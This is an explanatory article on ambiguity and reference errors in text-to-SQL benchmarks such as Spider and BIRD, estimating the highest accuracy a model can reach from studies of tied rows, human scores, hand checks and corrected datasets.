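Code can also generate the competing query in many of these cases. Pourreza and Rafiei automatically replaced "sort and take the top row" with "return every row that equals the maximum or minimum". They left longer lists, such as a top five, unchanged because those were harder to rewrite. They looked for queries that return an arbitrary row from each group by moving the benchmarks to PostgreSQL, a stricter database system, and checking which ones it rejected.

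Xu and colleagues extended this approach to all their types except column choice. Their program checks how each reference query settles a choice, and skips questions that contain a clue such as "all" or "distinct". They tested it on 85 known cases and it found 50, including every tie and 27 of the 34 counting cases. It found none of the aggregation-level cases, because an average at the wrong level can take many forms in SQL.

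The program also flagged many questions that were not open, so someone still has to read the questions it finds. A later review rejected 540 of the 1,259 references that appeared to take the less common interpretation, most often because the question's wording already settled the choice. For example, "list the students with the highest" score asks for several students, even without the word "all".

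Column choice is much harder to automate. The reference query for the Riverside question contains one column, and a program can't tell from the SQL that two others would also fit. It could search the database for every column that contains "Riverside", but it would still have to judge which of them a person might mean. The search would also miss cases like "doctor's diagnosis", where the question contains no value to search for. This gap is serious because column choice was the largest type in Xu and colleagues' collection, with 19 of the 57 open cases.

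Language models can help with the reading, but they miss many errors. Zhu and Choi had a model look for annotation errors of all kinds before human experts checked the same questions. About 91% of the errors it reported were real, but it found only about a quarter of the errors the experts identified.

Hu and colleagues spent about 2.5 hours on each question, listing its ambiguous phrases, the possible interpretations of each, and a query for every combination of interpretations. On a second pass, they found annotation mistakes in more than 60% of the questions, including missed interpretations. A final check found mistakes in fewer than 2%.

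## Why a single reference answer limits accuracy

Underspecified questions limit every model's expected score, even for a model that never makes a mistake. Pourreza and Rafiei concluded from their study of Spider and BIRD that a perfect model could not reach perfect accuracy on them. The argument has four premises:

1. Some questions have several valid interpretations, which give different results.
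2. The benchmark accepts the result of only one of them.
3. The model returns one answer.
4. Nothing the model can see reveals which interpretation the authors took.

If all four are true, the model has to guess what the authors meant, and some of its guesses will be unlucky.

### The accuracy ceiling

The size of the loss depends on how likely each interpretation is. Let q(i,j) be the probability that the authors took interpretation j of question i, given everything available to the model. For "Who is the tallest superhero?", the answer could be a single hero or every hero tied for tallest. If 70% of people who write such questions want a single hero, the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A clear question has one interpretation with probability 1. Interpretations that return the same result on the benchmark's database count as one, because execution accuracy compares only results.

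A model that picks interpretation j gets the mark with probability q(i,j), so its best choice is the most likely interpretation. Over N questions, the best expected score is

accuracy ceiling = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ q(i,j)

A model can't beat this limit by varying its answers. If it picks interpretation j with probability r(i,j), its expected mark on the question is Σⱼ r(i,j) × q(i,j). This is a weighted average of the q values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. On the superhero question, a model that always returns one hero has an expected mark of 0.7. Returning one hero 70% of the time and all the tied heroes 30% of the time lowers this to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

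The losses grow quickly when a question leaves several choices open. The question about total revenue for each nation has four open choices and 32 combinations. If all 32 were equally likely, any guess would be right about 3% of the time. Even if 90% of analysts agreed on each of the four choices separately, the most popular combination would be right only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time.

### A worked example

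Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 80 are clear and 20 have two equally likely interpretations. A model that makes no mistakes gets all 80 clear questions right and expects to get half of the others:

(80 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 90%

The actual score depends on luck. If the reference answers to the 20 questions were chosen independently, each guess is like a coin toss. The number of correct guesses then has a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, so the standard deviation of the score is √5, or about 2.2 points. The model scores between 88 and 92 about 74% of the time, and 95 or more about 2% of the time. To score 100, it has to guess all 20 correctly, which has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

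The ceiling is higher when the authors' choices are less evenly divided:

| How the 20 questions divide | Chance that the best guess is right | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| three equally likely interpretations | 33% | 86.7% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 90% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 94% |
| 95–5 | 95% | 99% |

The chance of a perfect score depends heavily on the assumption that the question writers settled each question independently. Suppose instead that all 20 questions involve ties, and that the writers either always wanted one row or always wanted every tied row. A model that doesn't know which they wanted and always returns one row scores either 100 or 80. Its expected score is still 90, but it now has an even chance of a perfect score. Real benchmarks probably lie between these extremes, because question writers often follow conventions or unstated habits when a question leaves a choice open.

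### In what sense is a perfect score impossible?

A model could score 100%. The answer key is a fixed list of queries, so a program that stored the list would match all of it. A model without the list could also guess every answer correctly, since one of the 2²⁰ possible combinations of guesses in the example is completely right. But there is no reason to expect a perfect score from a model that has no further information about the authors' choices.

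The authors made their choices years ago, but q(i,j) is a probability because it reflects the model's limited information about those choices. Similarly, a face-down card has a one in four chance of being a heart, even though its suit is already fixed. The ceiling therefore depends on both the benchmark and the information available to the model, and it is higher for a model with more information.

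Returning only one answer is a rule of the test and has little to do with what models can do. Xu and colleagues gave four models questions that left one choice open and invited them to add queries for other interpretations. The models often returned a query for only one interpretation, but in 72–94% of those cases, the same model wrote the missing query correctly when asked for that interpretation alone. A benchmark that accepts a single query gives no credit for this ability.

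Xu and colleagues tested models on 100 BIRD questions, using both the original wording and exact descriptions of the reference queries. The models answered 49–74% correctly from the original wording and 96–100% from the descriptions, so they could write nearly all the reference queries when told exactly what was required. Not all of the gap comes from ambiguity, because the descriptions also spell out steps and output columns that a model might get wrong even when the question is clear.

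Extra information can't lower the ceiling, because a model can always ignore it. The information raises the ceiling when it changes which interpretation is the best guess, or makes the model's existing guess more likely to be right on average. Suppose the 20 ambiguous questions in the worked example involve ties, and the model learns from other questions by the same authors that they want one row 90% of the time. The ceiling rises from 90% to 98%, even though the questions are just as ambiguous.

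### Hints, examples and memorised answers

BIRD's hints are the most obvious source of extra information. Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DIVER*, which describes a system that writes its own hints. The question asks for the highest "eligible free rate" for students in Alameda County. The hint defines the rate as one named column divided by another, and the reference query contains the same division. The hint therefore settles which columns to use and that the answer should be a fraction, not a percentage.

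Nan and colleagues call this overlap answer leakage. CodeS-7B, a model built for writing SQL, scored 57.2% after training with the hints, but 41.7% when they tested it without the leakage. A version trained without hints scored about 45% in both tests. The first model had therefore partly learned to use hints, which an ordinary user would not supply.

Ambiguity does not explain the whole 15-point drop. Nan and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of hints to facts about stored values that anyone can find by searching the database, such as that it records a "state special school" as "SSS". *SEED* (2025), a paper on generating hints automatically, argues that a search can also supply the information in three of BIRD's four types of hint, all except those about calculations. A hint raises the ceiling on accuracy only when it settles something that the rest of the context leaves open. Hints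 that a search could replace save the model work, but the question and database together already had only one reasonable interpretation.

Past queries on the same database can also help systems interpret underspecified questions. An analyst who has seen a company's past reports knows which of two revenue columns its staff normally use. *BIRD-History* (2026) is a benchmark that supplies past SQL queries for this purpose. It also introduces a tool that finds relevant fragments of those queries, which improved all four text-to-SQL systems tested with it.

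A system can also learn the conventions behind a benchmark's test answers from its training set, because the same people usually wrote both. Xu and colleagues point out that a system that retrieves training examples can copy those conventions into its answers. In a sample of difficult questions, Pourreza and Rafiei found that a model trained on Spider mishandled ties as often as the reference queries did. GPT-4, which was given only a few examples in its prompt, did so less often.

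Finally, a model may have seen the test questions and their answers in training. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by having GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question, ranking them by how far their grammar was from the original, and testing six models on them. On Spider, every model lost more than 10 points on the most distant paraphrases, while accuracy on BIRD hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised parts of Spider, which is five years older than BIRD.

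The evidence for memorisation is suggestive but not conclusive. Spider's original questions may be worded unusually like SQL, and any distant paraphrase would lose that advantage. For BIRD, *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) reports that only 4.2–5.6% of the answers from several 2024 models matched the reference query exactly, after removing trivial differences, so those models are unlikely to have memorised the answer key word for word. However, a model could remember which column the reference uses without remembering the whole query, which would be enough to settle a column choice.

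The ceiling assumes that a model always picks the interpretation the benchmark's authors most likely took. A model may instead tend to pick another valid interpretation, even if it can estimate which one is more likely. On a set of BIRD questions about ties and counts, Xu and colleagues found 90 answers that matched the other valid interpretation and 37 that matched the reference. A model with this tendency can score well below the ceiling without making a mistake.

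### The same limit in statistics

Statisticians have studied this kind of limit for decades and call it irreducible error, or Bayes error. It is the lowest error rate any method can achieve when the same input can have different correct labels. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, mention medical images as a likely example, since even trained technologists can disagree about what an image shows.

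If p(y|x) is the probability of label y for input x, the best guess is wrong with probability 1 − maxᵧ p(y|x). The Bayes error is the average of this over all inputs. With interpretations as the labels, and a question with its context as the input, the formula gives

Bayes error = 1 − accuracy ceiling

The worked example has a Bayes error of 10%. Statisticians usually average the Bayes error over all the inputs that might occur in future, while the accuracy ceiling is an average over the questions in one benchmark.

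In *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022), Metzner, Schilling and colleagues demonstrated the limit with artificial data. They generated points from two overlapping clouds and trained three quite different methods to tell which cloud each point came from. All three reached the best possible accuracy, about 69%. A more powerful method would not have done better, because many points could have come from either cloud.

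The researchers also distorted the data to see whether the limit would change. One distortion replaces each coordinate with its sign, so that 0.2 and 3.7 both become 1. This destroys most of the information about where a point is, but the limit stays at 69% because the best guess depends only on which side of the midpoint the point falls. Similarly, a longer description of a database doesn't raise a benchmark's limit if it adds nothing about which interpretation the reference answer uses.

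### Adding reference errors

Some of the marks that a perfect model loses have nothing to do with ambiguity, because the reference itself is wrong. Renggli and colleagues say that both kinds of problem in the data create an irreducible error for any text-to-SQL system. The formula can include both. Let eᵢ be the probability that the reference for question i returns a result that is wrong under every reasonable interpretation, and let q(i,j) now apply to the cases where the reference is valid. A model that gives only valid answers can then expect at most

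(1/N) × Σᵢ (1 − eᵢ) × maxⱼ q(i,j)

The total loss on question i separates into two parts:

eᵢ + (1 − eᵢ) × (1 − maxⱼ q(i,j))

If each reference in the worked example has a 5% chance of being wrong, the highest expected score falls from 90% to 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. Of the 14.5 points lost, 5 come from reference errors and 9.5 from ambiguity. The loss from ambiguity is smaller than the original 10 points because, when the reference is wrong, the model loses the mark whichever interpretation it chooses.

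An earlier result about mislabelled data leads to the same number. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, consider a dataset with C possible labels and a Bayes error of R. If someone replaces a share ρ of the labels with labels chosen at random, the Bayes error becomes

R + ρ × (1 − 1/C − R)

With only two labels, a random replacement is right half the time, so 5% noise raises a Bayes error of 10% to just 12%. A question has so many possible SQL results that the chance of a random replacement being right, 1/C, is practically zero. The same noise then raises the error to 10% + 5% × 90% = 14.5%, as above.

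But real reference errors are not random. A model can match a wrong reference by repeating the annotator's mistake, by following a faulty hint like the one about K-12 or, as Renggli and colleagues note, by having seen the answer. It can therefore score above the formula's limit for a model that gives only valid answers.

It helps to keep the two losses separate, because correcting the references recovers only the marks lost to reference errors.

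### When a score is above the estimated ceiling

Luck is a reasonable explanation for a score far above the ceiling on a small benchmark, but not on a large one. Suppose BIRD's development set of 1,534 questions had the same mix as the worked example, with 20% of questions evenly split. The ceiling would again be 90%, but the standard deviation would be only about 0.6 points if the choices were independent. A score of 95% would be almost nine standard deviations above the ceiling.

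Another explanation is that the model had information the calculation left out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the benchmark's programming tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter with a particular name that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

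The estimate of the ceiling may also be wrong. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small images sorted into ten classes. A later project asked about 50 people to label each test image, and researchers used the labelers' disagreements to estimate the Bayes error. The estimate was higher than the actual error of an existing model, even though no model should be able to go below the Bayes error.

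The likely reason is that the two groups of labels came from different tasks. The original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, which the creators then shrank and checked. The later labellers saw only the shrunken versions, so they were less certain. The same mistake is possible with text-to-SQL. If people judge whether a question is ambiguous without reading the column descriptions, they will count ambiguity that the descriptions would resolve, and their estimate of the accuracy ceiling will be too low for a model that is given those descriptions.

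### Emotion labels and the choice of estimator

Nobody can observe the probabilities in the formula directly. They can be estimated by asking several people for their interpretation and using the share who choose each one, but with few people this underestimates ambiguity. Suppose three people label an item, and each is equally likely to choose either of two labels. They all agree a quarter of the time and divide two to one otherwise, so the larger share averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.75, when the true value is 0.5.

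More labels reduce this bias. Ushio and colleagues proved that, for two classes, the estimated Bayes error is too low on average but approaches the true value as the number of labels grows. They calculate that with about 50 labels per image, as in the CIFAR-10 project, the bias is at most 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of the task, but few datasets have that many labels.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much the estimation method can matter when labels are scarce. In the main dataset, GoEmotions, an average of 3.4 people labelled each short text for emotion. Inoshita compared several estimates of the Bayes error with the error rate of an existing classifier, which was 38.8% with seven classes. Dividing each estimate by this error rate gives the estimated share of the classifier's errors that no model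 could avoid.

| How Inoshita estimated the Bayes error | Unavoidable share of the classifier's errors |
|---|---|
| observed shares, after removing estimated labelling mistakes | about 38% |
| observed shares | about 52% |
| methods that correct for having few labels per text | 90–103% |

If the lowest estimate of the share of unavoidable errors is right, a better model could avoid most of the classifier's errors. The highest estimate is slightly above 100%, which would mean the classifier has already done better than is possible. Inoshita treats a share above 100% as a sign of a flawed estimate or leaked test labels, not as evidence of superhuman ability.

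The estimates differ partly because each text has few labels and partly because disagreement has two causes. Two people may label a text differently because it suggests two emotions, or because one of them made a mistake. This is the same distinction as between open choices and reference errors, and it is hard to make reliably with three or four labels per text. The only claim about GoEmotions that Inoshita kept, because it held under every method, is that at least about 33% of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. Results for offensive language and irony also depended heavily on the method.

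Text-to-SQL benchmarks provide even less evidence, since Spider and BIRD publish only one reference query per question. With one label, the most common label's observed share is always 100%, so the direct method would put the accuracy ceiling at 100% however ambiguous the questions were. A useful estimate needs other evidence, such as a second query for the same question or a new human judgement of the answers marked wrong.

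## Estimates of the highest reachable score

Estimates of the highest reachable accuracy on Spider and BIRD come from three sources: the score of a rewritten answer key, the score of human experts, and hand checks of the answers that strong systems got wrong. The estimates range from about 92% to 97%, but they measure different kinds of lost accuracy on different sets of questions.

### Marking a rewritten answer key

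Pourreza and Rafiei changed how the reference queries in three development sets handle ties. They then ran the new queries as if a model had written them and scored the results against the original references. The sets came from Spider, BIRD and Spider-DK, a version of Spider's questions that requires extra domain knowledge.

Queries that took the top row were rewritten to return every row tied for first place. Queries that had returned an arbitrary row from each group were rewritten to group also by the column whose values varied within the group. For example, a query that grouped people by name but also returned an id would now group by both, which changes the results only if two people share a name.

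These changes only remove arbitrary choices, so a fair marking rule would have given the new queries 100%. Execution accuracy gave them less:

| Development set | References changed | Score of the new key | Changed references that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 206 | 92.3% | about 80 (39%) |
| Spider-DK | 112 | 95% | about 27 (24%) |
| BIRD | 252 | 96.87% | about 48 (19%) |

The changes affected 16–20% of each set. Unchanged references match themselves, so every failure comes from a changed one. Exact set match was much stricter and rejected about 190 of the 206 changed Spider queries, because almost any rewrite alters the text.

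Most of the changed queries passed under execution accuracy, probably because the test data contain few ties. For example, two queries for the stadium with the highest average attendance count as a match on Spider, even though one returns all tied stadiums and the other returns only the top row. The changed queries failed more often on Spider than on BIRD, possibly because Spider's random databases give ties more chances to occur. Spider also has more of the faulty grouping queries, with 51 compared to BIRD's 20.

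BIRD was changing how it treated ties at the time. In July 2023, its organisers announced on the benchmark's official page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that queries with and without the tied rows were both valid. If Pourreza and Rafiei's test reflected that change, a strict comparison would have given a score below 96.87%.

Pourreza and Rafiei call these scores a loose upper bound on the accuracy models can achieve, because their program could rewrite only ties and grouping. They expect the true limit to be lower, since a perfect model would also lose marks on column choices and on references that make unsupported assumptions about the data.

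But the true limit could also be higher. The new key assumes that a model returns every tied row. A model that has learned from the training set that Spider's references usually take the top row could take the top row too and keep many of the lost marks. The ceiling formula uses the score of the best strategy, and 92.3% is the score of just one valid strategy. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how many marks a careful analyst who doesn't know the benchmark's conventions would lose to ties and grouping, but it doesn't strictly bound what a model can score.

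### Re-marking failed answers on Spider

Pourreza and Rafiei also checked failed answers by hand, which can catch problems that no program can fix by rewriting. The answers came from two systems, DIN-SQL and T5-large + PICARD. DIN-SQL, their own system, divides the task into steps and prompts GPT-4 for each one. T5-large + PICARD is a smaller model trained on Spider's questions, with a filter that blocks invalid SQL during generation. Both systems failed the same 102 of Spider's 1,034 development questions.

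For each of these questions, two annotators judged the reference query and one query from each of the two systems. They didn't know where each query came from, and they could build their own databases to test it. When their judgements differed, each annotator wrote an explanation, read the other's, and decided whether to change their judgement. They still disagreed about four questions, and they attributed this to ambiguous wording or a subjective choice of interpretation.

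| Source of the query | Judged correct | Apparent count out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL | 81.6% | 80 |
| Reference | 67.3% | 66 |
| T5-large + PICARD | 25.5% | 25 |

The percentages match a total of 98 questions rather than 102, so they seem to exclude the four disputed ones. The paper's introduction gives 87% for DIN-SQL, but its results give 81.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

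On the full set of 1,034 questions, these judgements would add about 8 points to DIN-SQL's score and about 2.5 to T5-large + PICARD's. The corrections could be larger, because the annotators didn't examine questions that only one of the systems failed. They also didn't look for wrong answers that had been marked correct, and correcting those would lower both scores.

The counts also help to separate ambiguity from reference errors. Out of 98 questions, the annotators accepted 80 of DIN-SQL's queries and 66 of the references. The two must therefore both be correct on at least

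80 + 66 − 98 = 48

questions, and on at most 66. DIN-SQL thus lost between 4.6 and 6.4 points on questions where its answer and the reference were both acceptable. It lost another 1.4 to 3.1 points on questions where its answer was right and the reference was wrong.

A system that gave the same 80 answers and got every other question right would score 92.3%. The rewritten key happened to get the same score, but it lost marks only on ties and grouping, across the whole development set. The hand check covered every kind of problem, but only on questions that two particular systems had failed.

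The main weakness of the hand check is that the annotators were the paper's two authors, who also built DIN-SQL. Hiding the source of each query helps, but people who built a system may recognise its style. Still, the annotators didn't accept everything. On the same questions, they rejected three-quarters of the answers from T5-large + PICARD and a third of the references. An independent team could well get a different figure from 81.6%, but it would have to disagree with them about very many queries to bring the loss close to zero.

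### Is the human score a ceiling?

The most widely quoted target on BIRD is the human score of 92.96%. When Google Cloud announced a score of 76.13% for one of its models, for example, it said that progress gets harder as scores approach the human score. This reasoning depends on 92.96% being close to the highest reachable score, which is doubtful given how the human score was measured.

BIRD's human score is the accuracy of its annotators' first attempts at the hidden test set, where about 126 of 1,789 queries failed. Each annotator had answered at least 9 of 10 questions correctly in an entrance test on writing SQL. Li and colleagues divided the benchmark into ten batches. The annotators first worked through eight, which became the public training and development sets, while experts corrected their mistakes. Li and colleagues regarded this work as the annotators' training. The annotators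 then wrote queries for the last two batches, the hidden test set, without help.

The annotators and experts produced the reference queries for the test set only after their first attempts, in a second round that followed BIRD's usual process of two independent queries and a discussion. Li and colleagues therefore marked the first attempts against an answer key that the same people had since helped to write.

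The human score could be lower or higher than the ceiling. It could be lower because some of the 126 failures must have been slips, such as forgetting a condition. A system that made no slips and read every question as the annotators did would score above 93%.

The human score could be higher than the ceiling for an outside model because the annotators had much more information. Before the test, they had worked on nearly 11,000 questions and received corrections from the experts who later settled the test references. They could have learned from this how those experts handled ties, names and repeats, which an outside model has to guess. A wrong first attempt could also count as correct if the annotators repeated the mistake in the second round.

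Mistakes shared by the annotators' first attempts and the final references may matter a good deal. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of BIRD's development questions contain an error. If the hidden test set had the same error rate, and most of its errors changed the result of a query, an expert who avoided all of them could not score close to 93%. So either the test set is much cleaner, or many of the errors don't affect the results, or the annotators made the same errors as the references. Nobody outside BIRD's team can check which of these explanations is correct.

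A better measure of ambiguity would be how often the two independent queries in the second round gave different results before anyone discussed them. Li and colleagues mention "numerous" mismatches, most of them caused by questions with unclear intent, but they give no count.

The 92.96% is best understood as the rate at which a trained group agreed with its own later, more careful answers. This makes it a useful reference point, but a model could score higher without understanding questions better than a human expert, and a newcomer who made no mistakes could score lower.

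### Two corrected versions of BIRD

The third kind of evidence comes from the failures of a model that is close to the limit. This works best on questions with few reference errors, since otherwise those errors may cause most of the failures. In 2024, BIRD's organisers published Mini-Dev, a smaller set of 500 development questions. The company Arcwise corrected it by hand, and four researchers, including Zhu and Choi, then corrected it further with the help of SQL experts and language models.

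The team released the result in two versions of 498 questions each. Arcwise-Plat-Full has corrections to the questions, hints and reference queries, while Arcwise-Plat-SQL has corrections only to the reference queries and keeps the original questions and hints, including their faults.

Arcwise-Plat-Full and Arcwise-Plat-SQL differ in how they correct the BIRD question about special schools with the most enrollees "from grades 1 through 12". The original reference query used K-12 enrollment, and it could return rows for whole school districts as well as schools. Both versions correct the query to exclude districts. Arcwise-Plat-Full also changes the question to ask about K-12, while in Arcwise-Plat-SQL the model must still infer from the faulty hint that the reference uses K-12.

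Zhu and Choi used the two versions to test ReViSQL-BIRD-K2.6 (ReViSQL for short), which they based on the openly available model Kimi-K2.6. They trained it by reinforcement learning on their corrected BIRD training questions, rewarding it when its queries returned the same results as the reference queries.

| | Arcwise-Plat-Full | Arcwise-Plat-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| References corrected | 132 (26.5%) | 80 (16.1%) |
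| Questions corrected | 88 (17.7%) | 0 |
| Hints corrected | 97 (19.4%) | 0 |
| ReViSQL's score with one query | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| ReViSQL's score with a vote among 16 queries | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| Failures attributed to ambiguity | 20 | 24 |
| Failures attributed to the model | 10 | 10 |

In the vote, the model writes 16 queries for a question, a program groups them by their results, and a query from the largest group becomes the answer. Voting added 1.6 points with the original wording but only 0.4 points with clean questions. Zhu and Choi conclude that voting mainly makes up for ambiguity. This fits the ceiling formula, since voting makes the model vary less between interpretations.

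Zhu and Choi describe both of the voting scores as human-level, but they compare a model's score on corrected development questions with people's score of 92.96% on the original hidden test. Nobody has reported a human score on either Arcwise-Plat version. The sample is also fairly small. The 95% confidence interval around 93.0% runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, so the model's accuracy could be slightly below or above the human score.

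### What ReViSQL still gets wrong

Zhu and Choi examined ReViSQL's most frequent wrong query for every question it failed after voting. The 64 failures, 30 on Arcwise-Plat-Full and 34 on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, came from 43 different questions because the model failed some questions in both versions. Two members of the team read each case and attributed 44 of the failures (69%) to ambiguity in the question.

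In 20 of the 44, the question left the form of the output unclear. One asks for a ratio of male in-patients to outpatients, which the reference gives as a percentage and ReViSQL as a plain ratio. In another 15, the scope of a condition or a calculation was unclear. One asks for footballers who prefer their left foot and have "at least one record" of a low work rate. The reference requires both facts to appear in the same record, but ReViSQL accepts them in different records of the same player. In the remaining 9, it was unclear which column, table or value a word referred to. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county, as in the question about Riverside.

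The other 20 failures were the model's own mistakes. In 12 of them, ReViSQL missed a feature of the data that the query had to account for, such as district rows in a table of schools. In 3 it ignored a usable hint, and in 5 it made some other error, such as leaving out a requested column.

Ambiguity explains most of the failures, but the failures are a small share of all the answers. ReViSQL lost 20 of 498 marks to ambiguity on Arcwise-Plat-Full (4.0 points) and 24 of 498 on Arcwise-Plat-SQL (4.8 points). If it had made no other mistakes, it would have scored about 96% and 95% respectively. These are probably the best available estimates of the highest reachable score on BIRD after its references have been corrected. The difference between them suggests that rewriting the questions recovered less than a point of the marks lost to ambiguity.

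Zhu and Choi judge ReViSQL's reading of one question, which asks for a ratio, differently in Arcwise-Plat-Full and Arcwise-Plat-SQL. The corrected hint in Arcwise-Plat-Full specifies the denominator, so they count ReViSQL's narrower denominator as a mistake. Arcwise-Plat-SQL keeps the original hint, which doesn't include the formula, so they count the same reading as defensible there. This fits the idea that the ceiling depends on the information a model receives.

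#### How reliable is the count?

The classification depends on the judgement of two people who had trained the model and reached agreement by discussion. Attributing a failure to the question makes the model look better, and such judgements are hard to make consistently. Xu and colleagues' two judges agreed on only 53% of cases.

Zhu and Choi also assumed that every corrected reference was right, so they had no category for references that were still wrong. At least one of the cases they classed as ambiguous seems to have a wrong reference. The question asks about posts tagged "humor", and the reference returns only posts whose sole tag is "humor", while ReViSQL's query returns every post with the tag. A post with two tags is still tagged "humor", so the reference hardly seems a reasonable interpretation. Reclassifying such cases as reference errors wouldn't change the highest score available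 to a valid answerer, but it would mean that better references could recover more of the lost marks.

The estimate may also be too high for other models. The team that corrected the test references also corrected ReViSQL's training questions, so the team's habits probably appear in both. The training data clearly affect the score. When Zhu and Choi trained the same base model on BIRD's original questions, its score fell by 5 points on Arcwise-Plat-Full and 7 on Arcwise-Plat-SQL. They found that the model had learned to reproduce mistakes in the original references, such as counting repeated rows. A model with no exposure to either set of habits might lose more than 4 or 5 points to ambiguity.

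Finally, the estimate covers only ambiguity that changes the answer on one particular database. During training, Zhu and Choi used the program VeriEQL to look for small databases on which ReViSQL's query and the reference would give different results. It found such databases for about a third of the queries that had matched the reference on the benchmark's own data. In one example, the reference averages the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averages the prices of individual items. The two agree only because each of that customer's orders contains a single item. Some of these queries are wrong and match by chance, and others may be valid second readings of the question, but either kind could stop matching the reference if the database changed.

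In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) concluded that flawed labels caused a similar share of a strong system's apparent failures, more than two-thirds, on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. They audited the benchmarks with two automatic checks. One translates a SQL query back into words and compares them with the question, and the other runs the query on small invented inputs. These benchmarks still had their original labels, whereas Zhu and Choi's had already been corrected. Correcting the labels removes one large source of false failures, and ambiguity then accounts for most of those that remain.

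### How far is the leaderboard from the ceiling?

The best score on BIRD's leaderboard was 71.83% in July 2024. Google's Gemini-SQL2, a system built on a single model, reached 80.04% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. In late August 2026, the best score was 82%, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

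A score of 82% is 11 points below the human score and about 13 below the estimates from ReViSQL's failures. It would be a mistake to conclude that the leading systems have 13 points left to gain, because the leaderboard doesn't use corrected references. The figures for Arcwise-Plat-SQL allow a rough estimate of the ceiling on the original ones. The team corrected 16.1% of the references, and ambiguity cost ReViSQL 4.8% of the marks on the corrected set. If every corrected reference had originally returned a wrong result, a model that gave only valid answers could expect at most about

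(1 − 0.161) × (1 − 0.048) = 80%

on the uncorrected Mini-Dev questions. This is probably too low, because some corrections may not have changed the result on BIRD's database. Others may have replaced one reasonable interpretation with another. Models can also score above this figure by making the same mistakes as the references. Still, reference errors could account for most of the distance between the leaderboard and the estimates of 95% and 96%.

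The estimate also comes from development questions, while the leaderboard uses the hidden test set, where systems tend to score higher. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a small text-to-SQL model, reports 59.39% on the development set and 68.03% on the test set. The test score was higher at every difficulty level, with the largest gap, 19 points, on moderate questions, so a different mix of easy and hard questions can't fully explain the difference.

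The same gap existed when BIRD came out. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 46.35% on the development set and 54.89% on the test set. BIRD's organisers corrected errors in the development set that September, which raised GPT-4's score there to 49.15% and closed about a third of the gap. This suggests that the test references contained fewer errors from the start, and that the ceiling on the leaderboard is somewhat higher than 80%. Only BIRD's organisers can read the test references, so outside researchers can't determine how much higher it is.

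## When a score measures agreement with the question writers

When a question leaves a choice open, a model is marked correct only if it makes the same choice as the question writers. Part of its score therefore measures agreement with them. Xu and colleagues examined how large that part is on BIRD and Spider. They inferred the writers' conventions from the reference queries and tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna).

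### How much the wording costs

The models scored 49–74% on 100 BIRD questions as written and 96–100% on exact descriptions of the reference queries, a gap of at least 22 points for every model.

The gap is roughly an upper limit on the marks lost to ambiguity, because the description also settles points that a careful reader could have worked out from a clear question. The description also repeats the reference's errors, such as the one in the BIRD question about double-bonded oxygen, so a model can get the mark with an answer that doesn't fit the question. Some of the gap is due to chance, since a model may fail a question on one try and pass it on another.

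The gap narrowed but didn't close when Xu and colleagues accepted answers with extra or reordered columns, so differences in format explain only part of it. GPT-6 Sol solved 59 of the 100 questions without exploring the database and only 61 when it could first run up to 30 queries.

To break the gap down, Xu and colleagues used a larger set of 481 BIRD and 150 Spider questions. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned one cause to each question that a model failed as written but answered correctly from the description. Most failures came from four causes:

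- the answer had different output columns
- the model matched a phrase to a different column or value
- the question left out a requirement
- the model's answers varied from one run to the next

Opus put 16 questions in a separate category for open choices, while GPT-6 Sol, given the same evidence, put 35 there. The two models agreed on the cause of only 53% of the failures (κ = 0.44), which is well above chance but too low to support a precise share for any one cause. The categories also overlap with ambiguity as defined here. For example, a phrase that fits two columns is an open choice, but a labeller could file it under the second cause.

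This count of failures also leaves out every ambiguous question on which the model happened to choose the question writers' interpretation. Finding those requires looking at the reference queries.

### Different authors, different conventions

Xu and colleagues' program, described earlier, skips questions with a clue such as "all" or "distinct" and reads from the SQL which interpretation each remaining reference takes. These are the results for BIRD and Spider together, from both the training and development sets:

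| Open choice | Open questions | References with the less common interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "than any": more than one of them, or more than all | 15 | 46.7% |
| one tied row or every tied row | 3,223 | 12.3% |
| count joined rows or separate things | 2,758 | 8.6% |
| rank by single values or by group totals and averages | 259 | 5.8% |
| keep or skip missing values | 1,656 | 1.6% |
| keep or drop rows without a match | 12,467 | 0.04% |

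The last two rows show conventions so strong that a model that knows them will rarely lose a mark. The first row shows almost no convention to learn, though 15 questions is a small sample.

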